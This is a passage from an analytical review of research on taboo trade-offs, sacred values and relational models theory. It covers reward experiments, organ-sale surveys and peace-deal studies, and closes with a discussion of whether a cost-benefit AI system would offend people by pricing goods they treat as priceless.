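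The researchers tested this in three experiments. In the first, 614 students judged how likely other students were to help load a sofa into a van in return for nothing, cash or sweets. In the second, 159 students spent three minutes dragging circles across a computer screen. Some got 10 cents or $4, some got five jelly beans or half a pound of them, and the rest heard nothing about a reward. In the third, 90 students worked on number puzzles, the last of which had no solution, and the researchers timed how long they kept trying. The rewards were cash or chocolate, and the students were told the chocolate's price.

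Heyman and Ariely reported that people worked less for a little cash than for nothing. They also found that people offered jelly beans worked equally hard however many they were offered, and that people offered chocolate responded to it as they would to cash once they were told its price. This last result would be the most useful for relational models theory, because the chocolate was the same and only its meaning changed.

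The journal no longer has full confidence in these results. In *Expression of Concern* (Bauer and Ariely, 2021), the journal's editor and Ariely acknowledged 13 cases in which the reported statistics didn't match each other. In six of them, three in the first experiment and three in the third, a result reported as statistically significant would not be significant if the other reported figures were right. Ariely could not find the original data, so nobody can check the reported figures against it.

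The mismatches may have an innocent explanation. Francis (2023), in *Letter to the Editors of Psychological Science*, suggests that the paper mislabelled *t* statistics as *F* statistics. In comparisons like these, *F* is the square of *t*. One result in the third experiment has an *F* of 2.52 and a p-value of 0.014, but that *F* should give a p-value of 0.116. If 2.52 is really a *t*, then 0.014 is correct. The same correction removes all but one of the inconsistencies. The published graphs are roughly consistent with it, though matching them closely requires some odd group sizes. Francis concludes that the original inferences "might be valid".

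That would settle the arithmetic, but not whether the data were sound. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), in September 2026 the same journal retracted a different paper co-written by Ariely, after outside analysts found signs of tampering in its data. The retraction is a reason to rely on new data where they exist, though it is not evidence against the 2004 experiments.

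*Rewarding More Is Better for Soliciting Help* (Imada, Chan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the sofa experiment with 2,203 Americans. The table shows how likely participants thought the average person was to help, on a scale from 1 to 11.

| Reward | Small (about $0.50) | Larger (about $5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 3.63 | 7.15 |
| Chocolate | 5.14 | 6.31 |
| Chocolate with its price | 4.75 | 5.86 |

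When the scenario did not mention a reward, the average was 6.15, so people again expected much less help for 50 cents than for nothing. But two other parts of the original result did not replicate. People expected more help for a larger present, and naming its price made little difference. Stating that there would be no payment (5.78) also made no clear difference compared with not mentioning payment, although Heyman and Ariely had expected an explicit "no payment" to make people think in market terms.

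In a second study, 999 British participants judged all the offers, beginning with the one that mentioned no reward. This time, the 50-cent offer scored slightly higher than the offer with no reward (5.35 against 5.15). So 50 cents may seem insulting only when people have no other offer to compare it with, which would make the effect fragile.

All of these participants were predicting what other people would do. FORRT's *Effort for Payment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no attempt to repeat the two experiments in which people did the work themselves. Imada and colleagues mention a similar 2012 study by Liu and colleagues, which offered people cash or soap for answering a survey. The amount of cash did not affect their effort, and a larger gift of soap reduced it. Without a successful replication, the experiments on effort are weak support for a relational theory, and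 they did not measure anger.

### Which rewards fit which relationship

Fiske has since helped develop a more detailed account. In *Relational Incentives Theory*, Gallus, Reiff and colleagues (2022) distinguish the means of an incentive, such as money or a present, from the scheme, the rule by which people get it. They argue that the scheme matters more, and that each relational model has a scheme that fits it.

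| Relational model | Fitting scheme | Who gets what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Participation | Anyone who makes a sincere effort is included | Free food for all who come to give blood |
| Authority ranking | Hierarchy | A superior decides whom to reward | A promotion at the boss's discretion |
| Equality matching | Balancing | Everyone gets the same | Parking spaces assigned by lottery |
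| Market pricing | Proportional | People get more the more they contribute | Pay for each piece produced |

The same thing can be given under any relational scheme. When Fiske first visited a family in an African village, his host would often give him a live chicken. Until he knew the culture, he couldn't tell whether it was a welcome into the community, a mark of deference, a present to be returned in kind, or the opening of a trade. Volunteers may be happy to receive a gift card as thanks, but take offence if it is given at a rate of $12 per half hour of help. A friend who fills in for a sick member of a band might like one of the band's records, but not five records per day of work.

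Gallus and colleagues predict that a scheme that fits the relationship strengthens it and makes people work harder. A scheme that doesn't fit usually makes people put in less effort and care less about the relationship, and may end the relationship altogether. But people sometimes welcome a poor fit as an invitation to relate in a new way. For example, an hourly worker offered a permanent job with family health insurance may take the offer as a sign of belonging and work harder.

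This exception makes the theory hard to refute. A poor fit between the scheme and the relationship would explain a fall in effort, and a recipient's wish for a different relationship would explain a rise. To make a prediction, researchers would have to find out beforehand what relationship people have and what relationship they want, which they seldom do. The most promising evidence that Gallus and colleagues cite comes from a trucking company that gave drivers detailed statistics on their performance. The statistics backfired only at sites where the company had already begun a programme to build a more cooperative culture, and helped at the others. The incentive was the same and the relationship apparently differed, but Gallus and colleagues have to presume which models the drivers were using. They acknowledge that most of their predictions remain untested.

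Gallus and colleagues' reading of the older studies also has problems. They count the Haifa fine as a proportional scheme in a setting where such a scheme did not belong, but the fine was flat, the same for parents eleven minutes late as for those an hour late. The French city charged by the quarter of an hour, which is much closer to a proportional scheme, and parents there became more punctual. Gallus and colleagues also suggest that proportional pay, rather than money itself, may explain results like Heyman and Ariely's. Yet Heyman and Ariely fixed each payment in advance, however much work people did. If the scheme is what matters, 10 cents should have done no more harm than five jelly beans.

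### Rewards for giving blood

Blood donation was an early test of whether paying people makes them less generous. Deschamps and Pénin trace the debate to Richard Titmuss, who argued in 1970 that paying donors could reduce the supply of blood. Studies of students in the 1970s found that moderate payments made them less willing to give, although larger payments made them more willing again.

Later field trials mostly suggest the opposite. The economists Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim studied thousands of American Red Cross blood drives and also ran randomised trials. When the Red Cross advertised a reward such as a gift card, more people came and more gave blood, and more valuable rewards had larger effects. Some, but not all, of the increase came from donors who would otherwise have gone to another drive nearby. Because these trials recorded real donations, they are better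 evidence of what rewards do than answers to hypothetical questions about a sofa.

They refute the simple idea that a material reward spoils any act of generosity, but not the account given by Gallus and colleagues, whose own example of a participation scheme is free food for blood donors. A gift card for everyone who comes is likewise a thank-you, while a price per pint would be a proportional scheme. To test whether the distinction matters, a trial could offer some donors a gift card and others the same sum as a price for their blood. It would also need to ask donors what they thought of the offer, because a rise in donations could hide a minority who were disgusted and stayed at home.

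### Paying more to avoid putting a price on love

People may also avoid a taboo trade-off by spending more than they need to. McGraw, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *The price of not putting a price on love*, asked 21 students to compare pairs of engagement rings. One ring might have a half-carat diamond and cost $1,275, while the other had a 1.25-carat diamond and no price. The students filled in the price that would make the two rings equally attractive, and then chose between them. They should therefore have chosen each ring about half the time, but they chose the more expensive one 89 per cent of the time. When the rings differed in size and colour but not in price, the choices split 58 to 42. At a wedding show, 91 per cent of visitors who faced the choice involving price picked the more expensive ring, but that group had only about eleven people.

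In a further study, 95 students imagined buying a container, either for the cremation of a loved one or for storing a grandfather clock. They were less willing to look for a cheaper container for the cremation. In another study, 106 students imagined buying cupcakes for a birthday party. They rated themselves less likely to ask for a discount if the party was for a loved one than if it was for an acquaintance (2.46 against 3.12), but more likely to ask for extra cupcakes (3.87 against 3.19).

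The cupcakes show that the students did not simply find haggling embarrassing. But a generous person would ask for extra cupcakes and not a discount, whether or not money and love belong to different relationships, because the cupcakes are a treat for the loved one and the discount benefits only the buyer. Generosity could also explain the choice of ring. And the students had no trouble naming a price for a bigger diamond when the researchers asked, which is odd if putting a price on a symbol of love is taboo.

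Nobody in these studies paid for anything, but McGraw and colleagues cite an investigation in which suppliers quoted more for a wedding than for a birthday when asked for identical cakes and photography. If couples are reluctant to bargain, suppliers can charge more, but they may also expect a wedding to be more work.

### Money in a peace deal

Offers of money can provoke anger when people have a large stake in what they are asked to give up. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to about 600 Israeli settlers, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students. Every deal required the participants' side to give up something that many of them held sacred, such as land, Jerusalem or the refugees' right of return. Some versions added a material benefit, such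 as a large sum of money. In others, the enemy also made a symbolic concession over something it held sacred.

Among people who considered the issue sacred, those who read the deal with the added material benefit reacted with more anger or more support for violence than those who read it without. A symbolic concession by the enemy had the opposite effect. People who did not consider the issue sacred showed no such backlash against the material benefit.

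Although the deals were hypothetical, this is some of the best evidence that money itself can cause outrage. In many scenario studies, the taboo option also has a worse outcome, such as a dead child or a more expensive medicine. Here the sacrifice was the same in both versions, and participants were angrier about the version with money even though it left people materially better off.

It is less clear that a relational mismatch caused these results. Fiske and Tetlock could argue that a people holds its land in common, so paying for it applies market pricing to communal sharing. The enemy's concession would then bring the deal closer to equality matching, because each side gives up something of the same kind. But Ginges and colleagues established only whether participants considered the issue sacred, not which relational model they applied to it. Tetlock's account of sacred values predicts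 the same results without referring to relationships. In that account, adding money makes the deal look more like a taboo trade-off, while a sacrifice on each side makes it look like a tragic one. Participants may also have taken the money to imply that they could be bought, and the concession as a sign of the enemy's respect.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers could keep the land and the amount of money the same and change only what the money is for. One group would read that the money was the price of the land, and another that it would help the whole community rehouse its displaced members. Both versions exchange something sacred for money, so if the second caused much less anger, the relationship the money expressed would have to be part of the reason.

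## Surveys and choice experiments that test rival explanations

Money could have made the peace deals more offensive for any of four reasons: a relational mismatch, a fear of harm or exploitation, a bad opinion of whoever proposed the deal, or a belief that nothing could make up for losing the land. Studies of organ sales are the main test of these explanations, because under each one, different changes would make a sale acceptable.

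| Explanation | Why selling a kidney gives offence | What should reduce the offence | Expected reaction to swapping a kidney for a kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational mismatch | It applies market pricing to something communal | A different relationship, even with the same payment | Milder offence than at a sale |
| Harm and exploitation | The poor sell because they are desperate, and the rich get the kidneys | Making sure that nobody is desperate and that kidneys go to those who need them | Little or none |
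| Bad character | Only a callous person would suggest it | Evidence of good motives | Little or none, since the donors seem generous |
| Absolute value | Nothing ordinary can offset the worth of a human body | Only another sacred value on the other side | Little or none, since both sides give something sacred |

One of the two main versions of the idea of an absolute value is Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca's protected value, which people refuse to trade off against other values, especially economic ones. *What's bad is easy* (Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin, 2007) describes three properties that protected values often have. First, quantity makes no difference, so an opponent of abortion may think one abortion is as bad as a hundred. Second, it matters who makes the trade-off. Third, people see protecting the value as a moral obligation, not just a personal preference.

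The other version is Tetlock's sacred-value-protection model, in which people respond to threats to sacred values with outrage and moral cleansing. Tetlock and colleagues concede that this model needs a classification of relationships, such as Fiske's, to locate the boundaries. To test it against the relational explanation, researchers need cases in which a trade threatens a sacred value without a relational mismatch, or the reverse.

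Protected values are often less absolute than people say. Someone who would never trade lives for money may hesitate when asked whether the health budget should grow enough to screen everybody for colon cancer. In experiments by Baron and Leshner that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, many people gave way when challenged like this, but some did not. In one set of scenarios about genetically modified wheat, 61.8 per cent of those with strict protected values still refused when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million.

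### Organ sales without desperate sellers

If people object to organ sales because they fear exploitation, they should stop objecting once nobody is desperate. Tetlock (2000) tested this in *Coping with trade-offs*. Econlib reports that 90 per cent of the people he surveyed opposed markets in organs and in adoption. Their main complaints were that the rich would get the organs and babies, that the poor would sell out of desperation, and that there might be non-market solutions. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor received vouchers for organs or babies, that everyone had a high guaranteed income, and that every other method had failed. Under these conditions, 60 per cent still opposed the markets.

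Answering the objections won over about a third of the opponents. These people had objected at least partly because they feared unfair access or what Fiske and Tetlock call deals of desperation. The other two thirds may have cared about something else, such as the relationship or the sanctity of the body. But they may also have found it hard to believe in a world without poverty, and some may not have wanted to back down after stating an opinion, so their refusal is weaker evidence against the harm explanation than it seems.

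Another way to find out why people object is to have them rate many transactions and see which complaints go together. Econlife's *Repugnant transactions* (2023) summarises a study that did this. Moral outrage was the factor most closely tied to repugnance. Transactions in organs scored high on both outrage and the perceived need for regulation, while serving horse meat in restaurants scored low on both. These results are useful for describing opinion, but they don't help much to choose between the explanations, because it is almost true by definition that people find a sale repugnant when it outrages them.

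### Does it matter who pays for the kidney?

*Paying for Kidneys?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) reports a much larger survey, of 2,666 American residents. Respondents first learned how kidney donation works, how severe the shortage is and that paying donors is illegal, as it is everywhere except Iran. Each was then assigned one of eight systems for paying donors. The systems differed in whether donors received cash or noncash benefits such as tax credits and tuition vouchers, whether the payment was worth $30,000 or $100,000, and whether a public agency or the patient paid. Respondents chose between their system and the current one five times, each time with a different assumption about how many more transplants payment would produce.

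On average, 57 per cent supported payment even if it produced no extra transplants, and about 70 per cent did if it provided a kidney for everyone who needed one. But about 46 per cent supported payment and 21 per cent opposed it regardless of the number of transplants, while 18 per cent switched from opposition to support once the gain was large enough.

The constant opponents don't necessarily have a protected value, as a simple model used by Elias and colleagues shows. With the notation slightly changed, a respondent supports a system if S + bQ is greater than zero, where Q is the number of extra transplants, b is how much the respondent values each one, and S is how much they like the system regardless of results. Someone who dislikes payment has a negative S and switches to supporting it when Q exceeds −S/b. Suppose Q is measured as the percentage of the shortage that payment would eliminate,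 and b is 1. A person whose S is −30 switches when payment eliminates more than 30 per cent of the shortage. A person whose S is −150 never switches in the survey, because Q can't exceed 100, but still puts a finite value on avoiding payment. Even more respondents supported payment whatever it achieved, so insensitivity to numbers isn't limited to people who think something is sacred.

Who paid had the largest effect. Support was about 15 percentage points lower when the patient paid than when a public agency did, regardless of how many transplants resulted. Neither the amount paid nor whether it was cash or other benefits affected support.

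Relational models theory can explain this pattern well. The donor gives the same kidney and gets the same money in both cases, but a payment from the patient looks like a sale, while one from a public agency can look like the community's thanks. The harm explanation fits equally well, because patients who can't afford $30,000 might go without a kidney if they had to pay. Elias and colleagues asked half the respondents to judge the systems by six moral principles, including exploitation, human dignity and fairness to donors and patients. The main reason these respondents gave for opposing payment by patients was unfair allocation of kidneys. To separate the explanations, a survey could describe a system in which patients pay donors directly and the government then refunds the patients in full, so that access is equal but the transaction still looks like a sale.

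The features of the system, the number of transplants and respondents' social background together explained only 5 per cent of the variation in support. Adding respondents' moral judgments raised this to 30 per cent. Some opponents also gave up money to keep to their position. When Elias and colleagues offered respondents a reward if they let the researchers donate to a foundation that favours paying donors, only 21.4 per cent of the constant opponents accepted, compared with 42.9 per cent of the others.

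Majority support for paying donors is hard to reconcile with the 90 per cent opposition in Tetlock's survey. Respondents in the later survey had read a long explanation of the shortage, and opinion may have changed over the years. They were also judging a fixed payment within a regulated system, whereas Tetlock had asked about markets. If that explains the gap, it supports the relational view that people object more to an organ being for sale than to a donor receiving money. But the later survey did not measure outrage, and people can vote for a policy that makes them uncomfortable.

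### Kidney swaps

Paired exchange, in which two patients swap donors, is a textbook case of equality matching, since each pair gives one kidney and receives one.

Countries that ban payment for kidneys have adopted kidney exchange, although people should find such swaps distasteful if, as Fiske and Tetlock think, it is often grotesque to offer an eye for a kidney. In the United States, the main obstacle was the wording of a law. *Kidneys, Commerce, and Communities* points out that Congress wrote its 1984 ban on organ markets broadly enough to cover more than money. In 2007, Congress amended the law to make clear that the ban did not apply to paired exchange.

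The other explanations easily account for this. Nobody exploits anyone, both donors are acting out of love, and neither side gives up anything sacred for an ordinary good. A defender of the relational explanation could say that each donor is really making a gift to a relative, and that the swap only changes how the gift is delivered. This is plausible, but the defender would be reclassifying the exchange after learning that people accept it, which is the circular reasoning that critics of the theory worry about. Legal acceptance is also an imperfect measure of feeling, because people may approve of a practice that saves lives and still find it a little distasteful.

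Researchers could ask people about two couples who exchange a kidney for part of a liver. Unlike a kidney-for-kidney swap, this exchange requires someone to decide how much of one organ is worth how much of the other. If people accept it as readily as a kidney swap, balanced exchange of body parts isn't taboo. If they don't, they may be objecting to the need for an exchange rate rather than to the move to equality matching.

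### Political differences

The libertarians whom Tetlock and colleagues surveyed hardly minded organ and vote sales, but they had taboos of their own. In their open-ended answers, they directed their anger mostly at "moral busybodies", people who keep inventing harms to third parties to justify new regulations. Individual autonomy seems to be their sacred value, and interference with a market violates it. However, Fiske and Tetlock expected a move away from market pricing, such as this interference, to cause less offence than a move towards it.

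Liberals and conservatives agreed about most purchases, but liberals were more offended by paying for medical care or a legal defence, even though both are ordinary purchases in the United States. The researchers had predicted this because they thought liberals might see charging for these services as putting a price on life and justice. Their prediction is better evidence than an explanation found afterwards would be. But liberals also worry more about people who can't afford a doctor, so the harm explanation predicts the same difference.

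### What weighing the options says about a person

Tetlock and colleagues counted inferences about character as part of their outrage score, which makes it difficult to test whether those inferences cause outrage. Anger and harsh judgments were correlated at 0.52, but we can't tell from this which came first.

Another of Tetlock's studies comes closer to isolating character. According to Econlib, he sorted students by whether they favoured abortion rights, opposed them or were ambivalent, and showed them politicians who defended a position in different ways. Some politicians denied that there was a trade-off, some admitted it, and some discussed the legitimate concerns on both sides and gave philosophical reasons for their conclusion. The more complex a politician's reasoning, the less their own side trusted and respected them, which Tetlock calls the "traitor" effect. The other side gave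 politicians who reasoned in more complex ways little credit for fairness, and only the ambivalent students preferred them.

The politicians reached the conclusion their supporters wanted and nobody mentioned money, so the students were apparently reacting to what the reasoning revealed about the politicians' loyalty. In the liver transplant experiment, people did respect a director who took a long time to choose between two boys, but everyone could see that both lives were sacred. A committed opponent of abortion may see only one sacred value in the debate, so a politician who weighs both sides seems to be making a taboo trade-off rather than a tragic one.

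But a bad opinion of the proposer can't be the whole explanation. The kidney survey presented the proposals as impersonal policies, with no buyer, seller or politician to dislike, and a fifth of respondents still rejected them regardless of the benefits.

### Are taboo trade-offs confusing?

If taboo trade-offs perplex people, as Fiske and Tetlock sometimes suggest, people should find them hard to judge.

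Lichtenstein and colleagues tested this with 248 participants, mostly students, and 22 scenarios. Eighteen of the scenarios were meant to be potentially taboo, such as one in which a car company does not recall dangerous cars because repairs would cost too much for the number of lives saved. The other four were harmless versions of some of these. Participants rated how much they disapproved of each plan and how far they agreed with various reasons for rejecting it. The reasons were either emotional, such as anger and disgust, or about difficulty, such as having too little information or seeing good and bad elements in conflict.

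Participants found the best and the worst plans easiest to judge. Among the 13 scenarios with above-average disapproval, disapproval and difficulty had a correlation of −0.80, so plans that drew more disapproval tended to be easier to judge. Among the other nine, the correlation was +0.82. Plans in the middle were harder, such as a hospital's decision to keep giving half its patients a placebo although early results suggested that the new cancer drug worked.

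This could mean that hard thinking softens people's disapproval. To check, the researchers gave 719 students three of the scenarios and made the scenarios harder to think about by scrambling the sentences or having the students remember a seven-digit number. Neither had much effect on disapproval, although students who were remembering a number asked for less money to accept a plan. In another experiment, the researchers told half of 274 people to think hard and the other half to let their feelings flow, and this also changed almost nothing. Lichtenstein and colleagues prefer a simpler interpretation, that people don't need to consider the details of a plan that is obviously wrong.

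They also asked participants who did not approve of a plan how much they would have to save in taxes or other costs before they would accept it. Some left the answer blank, and others demanded as much as ten billion dollars. Even among people who named absurdly large sums, those who named larger ones disapproved more. People seem to have used the sums to express how strongly they objected rather than to state what they would accept. This casts doubt on the idea that people in McGraw, Tetlock and Kristel's experiments put high, erratic prices on presents because they were struggling to invent an exchange rate. They may also have been using the prices to protest.

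Hanselmann and Tanner asked students in Zurich to make decisions themselves. In a taboo trade-off, the head of a flooded village's council chooses between better flood protection and a facelift for the village square. In a tragic trade-off, the head of a company chooses between safer working conditions and less pollution. The routine choice was between two job offers. The first experiment had 83 students, and for the second, Hanselmann and Tanner analysed 223 decisions by another group.

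| Average rating | Routine | Taboo | Tragic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, first experiment (1 to 7) | 2.89 | 2.34 | 5.25 |
| Difficulty, second experiment (1 to 7) | 3.77 | 3.11 | 4.64 |
| Negative emotions, first experiment (1 to 7) | 2.90 | 3.28 | 4.75 |
| Negative emotions, second experiment (1 to 5) | 1.86 | 2.07 | 2.74 |

In both experiments, students found taboo trade-offs easier than routine ones but somewhat more unpleasant. The difference in emotions was not statistically significant in the second experiment. These results fit the researchers' view that a sacred value works as a rule of thumb.

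But the taboo choices may have been easy because one option was much better. Almost any sensible person would protect a flooded village before redecorating it, even if they didn't consider safety sacred. The results also depended on the scenario. In the first experiment, the taboo choice about working conditions was about as difficult as the choice between jobs (2.85 vs. 2.89), and in the second, the flood scenario was only slightly easier than the job offers (3.51 vs. 3.77). A better comparison would include a routine choice with an equally obvious answer.

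Even with this weakness, the two sets of experiments make it unlikely that outrage comes from bafflement. People who face a category error should be unsure what to do, but these participants knew at once. The values may still be incomparable, because people can easily refuse a trade without being able to compare its two sides. A parent may have no idea how to calculate a price for a child and still find it very easy to refuse an offer.

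### Putting a number on the aversion to taboo trade-offs

If people dislike making a taboo trade-off in itself, ordinary surveys may exaggerate how much they value what they refuse to give up. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, tried to separate this dislike from the value people place on the thing itself. The model they used was first developed for transport policy. It extends a standard method of analysing choices, in which each option's score falls by a fixed amount for each extra death and each extra euro of cost, and people are more likely to choose the option with the higher score. The new model also subtracts a penalty from any option that costs less than the alternative but leads to more deaths. An option that costs more and saves lives has no penalty, since giving up money to save lives is not taboo.

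In July 2023, 708 Dutch adults each made 14 choices between health insurance policies that differed only in the monthly premium and the number of deaths from inadequate coverage. They were willing to pay €1.98 a month to save 1,000 lives under the standard model, but only €0.57 when the model included the taboo penalty. These amounts are per person, so the national totals are far larger. Respondents would also pay €20.26 a month to avoid an option that cut premiums below their current level at the cost of more deaths, and €9.23 to avoid one that led to more deaths and raised premiums, but raised them less than the alternative did.

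An example from the paper shows how the penalty works. Policy A cuts the premium by €5 but leads to 5,000 more deaths. Policy B raises the premium by €15 and prevents 10,000 deaths. With the estimated weights on deaths and premiums, A scores about 0.10 and B scores −0.43, so A would be preferred without a penalty. The taboo penalty of 0.95 lowers A's score to −0.85, so B is preferred instead. The standard model has no penalty, so it can account for such choices only by putting a higher value on each life.

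For the average respondent, then, the taboo is not absolute, because a saving of more than about €20 a month could outweigh it. But Smeele and colleagues found three groups that differed greatly, and the table shows how much each would pay per month.

| Share of respondents | To save 1,000 lives | To avoid more deaths for a lower premium than now | To avoid more deaths for a smaller increase in premium |
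|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | €0.17 | €6.84 | – |
| 31% | €2.98 | €38.29 | €25.13 |
| 52% | €0.43 | €16.91 | €6.10 |

The group with the strongest aversion was less likely to be religious than the largest group, and more likely to feel an obligation to care for vulnerable people. This supports Tetlock's view that sacred values need not be religious. The dash in the table means that the researchers set a group's penalty to zero, which makes the results look tidier than the data. They did this where the penalty was significantly positive, meaning that people seemed to favour the taboo option, because their theory did not allow for such a preference.

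A second experiment, by contrast, found no taboo penalty on average. Its 691 participants chose between policies for making lower-quality donor organs fit for transplant. The policies would reduce deaths on the waiting list and improve patients' quality of life but raise premiums. Only the smallest of four groups, about 16 per cent of respondents, showed a penalty, and the evidence for it was weak. The 3.5-fold difference therefore comes from one set of insurance choices and is not a general correction for surveys that put a price on life.

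Some of the penalty in the insurance experiment may also have a simpler cause, loss aversion. People often mind losses more than they welcome equal gains, and the options that Smeele and colleagues classify as taboo increase deaths from their present level. We also can't infer from the model why people are averse to these trade-offs, because the relationship between the insured and the patients was the same in every choice.

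### Taboos without a mismatch, and prices without a taboo

Some taboos do not involve applying the wrong relational model. Tetlock and colleagues use the term "forbidden base rates" for statistics that people refuse to use on moral grounds even if they are accurate. In one experiment, 330 students played insurance agents setting fire insurance prices. To make a fair profit, the company needed to charge an average of $100 in the safest neighbourhoods and $1,000 in the riskiest, or $430 everywhere. After setting a price for a customer in a high-risk neighbourhood, some students learned that 70 per cent of its residents were Black, while few residents of the safest neighbourhoods were Black.

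Of the 52 liberals who learned this, 27 lowered their price, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Liberals who had used the tainted statistics were also more interested in attending a rally for racial equality or an African American art show. In the related experiment about an insurance executive, liberals did not dispute the figures but said the company should not use them even if they were true. They were more opposed to charging higher prices in risky towns when most residents were Black than when most were White.

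The calculation of risk and price is the same in all these versions. Tetlock and colleagues accept that forbidden base rates "do not involve a cross-relational violation", but argue that using such statistics breaks a rule for applying a core value, in this case equality. Mismatch would then be only one of several sources of outrage. The absolute value explanation fits this case more easily because it requires only that racial equality be sacred. The harm explanation also fits more easily, since higher prices would burden people who have already suffered from discrimination.

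People also accept some prices that seem to put a value on life. Life insurance pays a fixed sum when someone dies, and insurers charge more to customers likely to die sooner. In Lichtenstein and colleagues' study, two insurance plans put a price on the risk of death, but only the one based on race drew strong disapproval. On a scale from 0 to 24, disapproval averaged 4.44 for charging smokers more than non-smokers. It averaged 18.41 for charging Black customers more than White ones, almost as high as for the company that would not recall its dangerous cars.

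Fiske and Tetlock could reply that life insurance doesn't trade a life for money, because the customer pays for the family's security and nobody gives up a life to collect the payout. This distinction probably matters to people, and a similar one might explain why they accept higher wages for dangerous work. But the distinction is about what the money buys and who loses by the deal, so it also fits the harm and absolute value explanations. To show that relationships make the difference, researchers would have to ask people beforehand what kind of relationship they think an insurer has with its customers, then test whether the answers predict which prices offend them.

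## Would an AI that reasons in costs and benefits break these boundaries?

An AI system that weighed costs and benefits in every decision could put a price on everything its users asked about, including what they consider priceless, whereas an insurer prices only a few kinds of risk. The argument that such a system would predictably cause outrage has five steps.

1. The system compares all options by a single measure, so it treats some amount of any good as worth a unit of any other.
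2. Comparing unlike things by ratios is market pricing.
3. People assign some goods, such as children, friendships and votes, to the other three relational models.
4. The system will therefore apply market pricing to goods that people think nobody should price.
5. People respond to this with outrage.

Fiske and Tetlock made the first half of this argument about economists in 1997. They wrote that economists' standard advice to officials is to translate every consideration into "a common utility metric", which they classed as market pricing applied to all social issues. They also thought that the method of deciding influences the result, so that a legislature tends to favour egalitarian policies because it votes, a Quaker meeting communal ones, and a cost-benefit analysis market ones. If this is also true of machines, a cost-benefit system asked about the shortage of transplant organs would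 lean towards paying for organs. But Fiske and Tetlock gave no data for their hypothesis, and noted as an exception that some legislatures have set up monarchies.

### Does weighing options require an exchange rate?

Expected utility theory, the standard formal account of rational choice, gives each outcome a number called its utility. It values a risky option at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose this person would be just as happy with Bangkok as with a lottery that offers a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 0.75. The 0 and 1 are arbitrary, so we could instead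 give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, and Bangkok would then get 4.

Suppose also that each extra $1,000 of spending money adds 0.25 on the first scale, and therefore 1 on the second.

| | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 4 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 5 |
| Cardiff's utility divided by Bangkok's | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Gain from Amsterdam to Bangkok | 0.75 | 3 |
| Gain from an extra $1,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
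| First gain divided by the second | 3 | 3 |

Cardiff is a third better than Bangkok on one scale and a quarter better on the other, so the ratio of their utilities depends on the scale and has no meaning of its own. Utility is an interval scale, the kind that Fiske and Tetlock associate with equality matching. Step 2 is therefore wrong if it refers to levels of utility. But ratios of differences in utility are the same on both scales, and they give an exchange rate. This person would pay up to $3,000 to go to Bangkok instead of Amsterdam. If we replace the two holidays with an afternoon at work and an afternoon with a dying father, the same calculation gives a price for the father's company.

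Even so, a system that maximises expected utility need not put a price on everything. If extra money adds less and less utility and can never add more than 10 in total, while losing a child takes away 1,000, no sum of money can make up for the loss. But a one in a million chance of losing the child takes away only 0.001, which a modest sum could offset. The theory's Continuity axiom requires this kind of sensitivity to small probabilities. In the encyclopedia's example, many people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. So the system could refuse to sell a child at any price and still put a price on small risks to the child, as parents do when they buy a cheaper, less safe car.

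A system might also be unable to rank some pairs of options. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires a complete ranking, and some use a set of utility functions to represent an agent that lacks one. The agent rejects an option only if another does at least as well on every function and better on at least one. Suppose an hour with a friend is worth $20 on one function and $500 on another. If someone offers $100 for the hour, accepting is better on the first function and worse on the second, so the agent may accept or refuse. If the offer is $600, accepting is better on both, so the agent should accept. This agent has a range of exchange rates between money and time with a friend, which may be no less offensive than a single rate.

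### Weighing is not the same as naming a price

According to the philosopher Thoma, expected utility theory requires agents to maximise expected utility "or to act as if one did". A system could therefore make choices that imply an exchange rate without calculating or stating it. People do this all the time, and they mainly object to the explicit comparison. So step 4 does not lead directly to step 5, because the system causes outrage only if it states its exchange rate or someone finds out that it has one.

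An exchange rate may be harder to leave unstated in an AI system than in a family. Family members settle by habit how much time to give one another, but an engineer who writes a utility function has to put numbers in it, and other people can read them. Users can also ask the system for its reasons, and it must then state the rate, withhold it or give a different reason. Withholding the rate may not prevent outrage, because people can object to the weighing even when it leads to the choice they want. In Tetlock and colleagues' experiment, the hospital director who saved the boy caused more outrage if he hesitated first.

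Whether step 3 holds depends on the setting. Fiske and Tetlock's examples of proper market pricing include explicitly weighing competing priorities in a federal budget, and people do not object to a system that compares the fees of nursing homes. The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a system will cause offence if it uses exchange rates in every setting and people can see that it does. Today's language models do not work from a written utility function, so only tests of their behaviour can show how far this conclusion applies to them.

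### One thought too many

Designers might try to keep the cost-benefit reasoning while preventing the offence. Whether this removes the violation or merely hides it depends partly on the system's reasons. Philosophers have a well-known thought experiment about such reasons, which Smyth (2018), in *Integration and Authority*, traces to the philosopher Charles Fried. Fried imagined a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. He thought it absurd to make the man flip a coin, but believed that this needed explaining. Bernard Williams objected in 1981 to the explanation itself. He argued that if the man thinks both that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he has "one thought too many", since his wife would hope that the first thought was enough.

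Smyth argues that Williams put this wrongly, because a moral theory need not require anyone to think about permissibility during a rescue, and there is nothing wrong with a theory that explains why the husband acted well. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, often reply that their theory only states what makes an act right and is not a method for making decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams's objection still applies to any utilitarian theory that connects what makes an act right with how people should make decisions.

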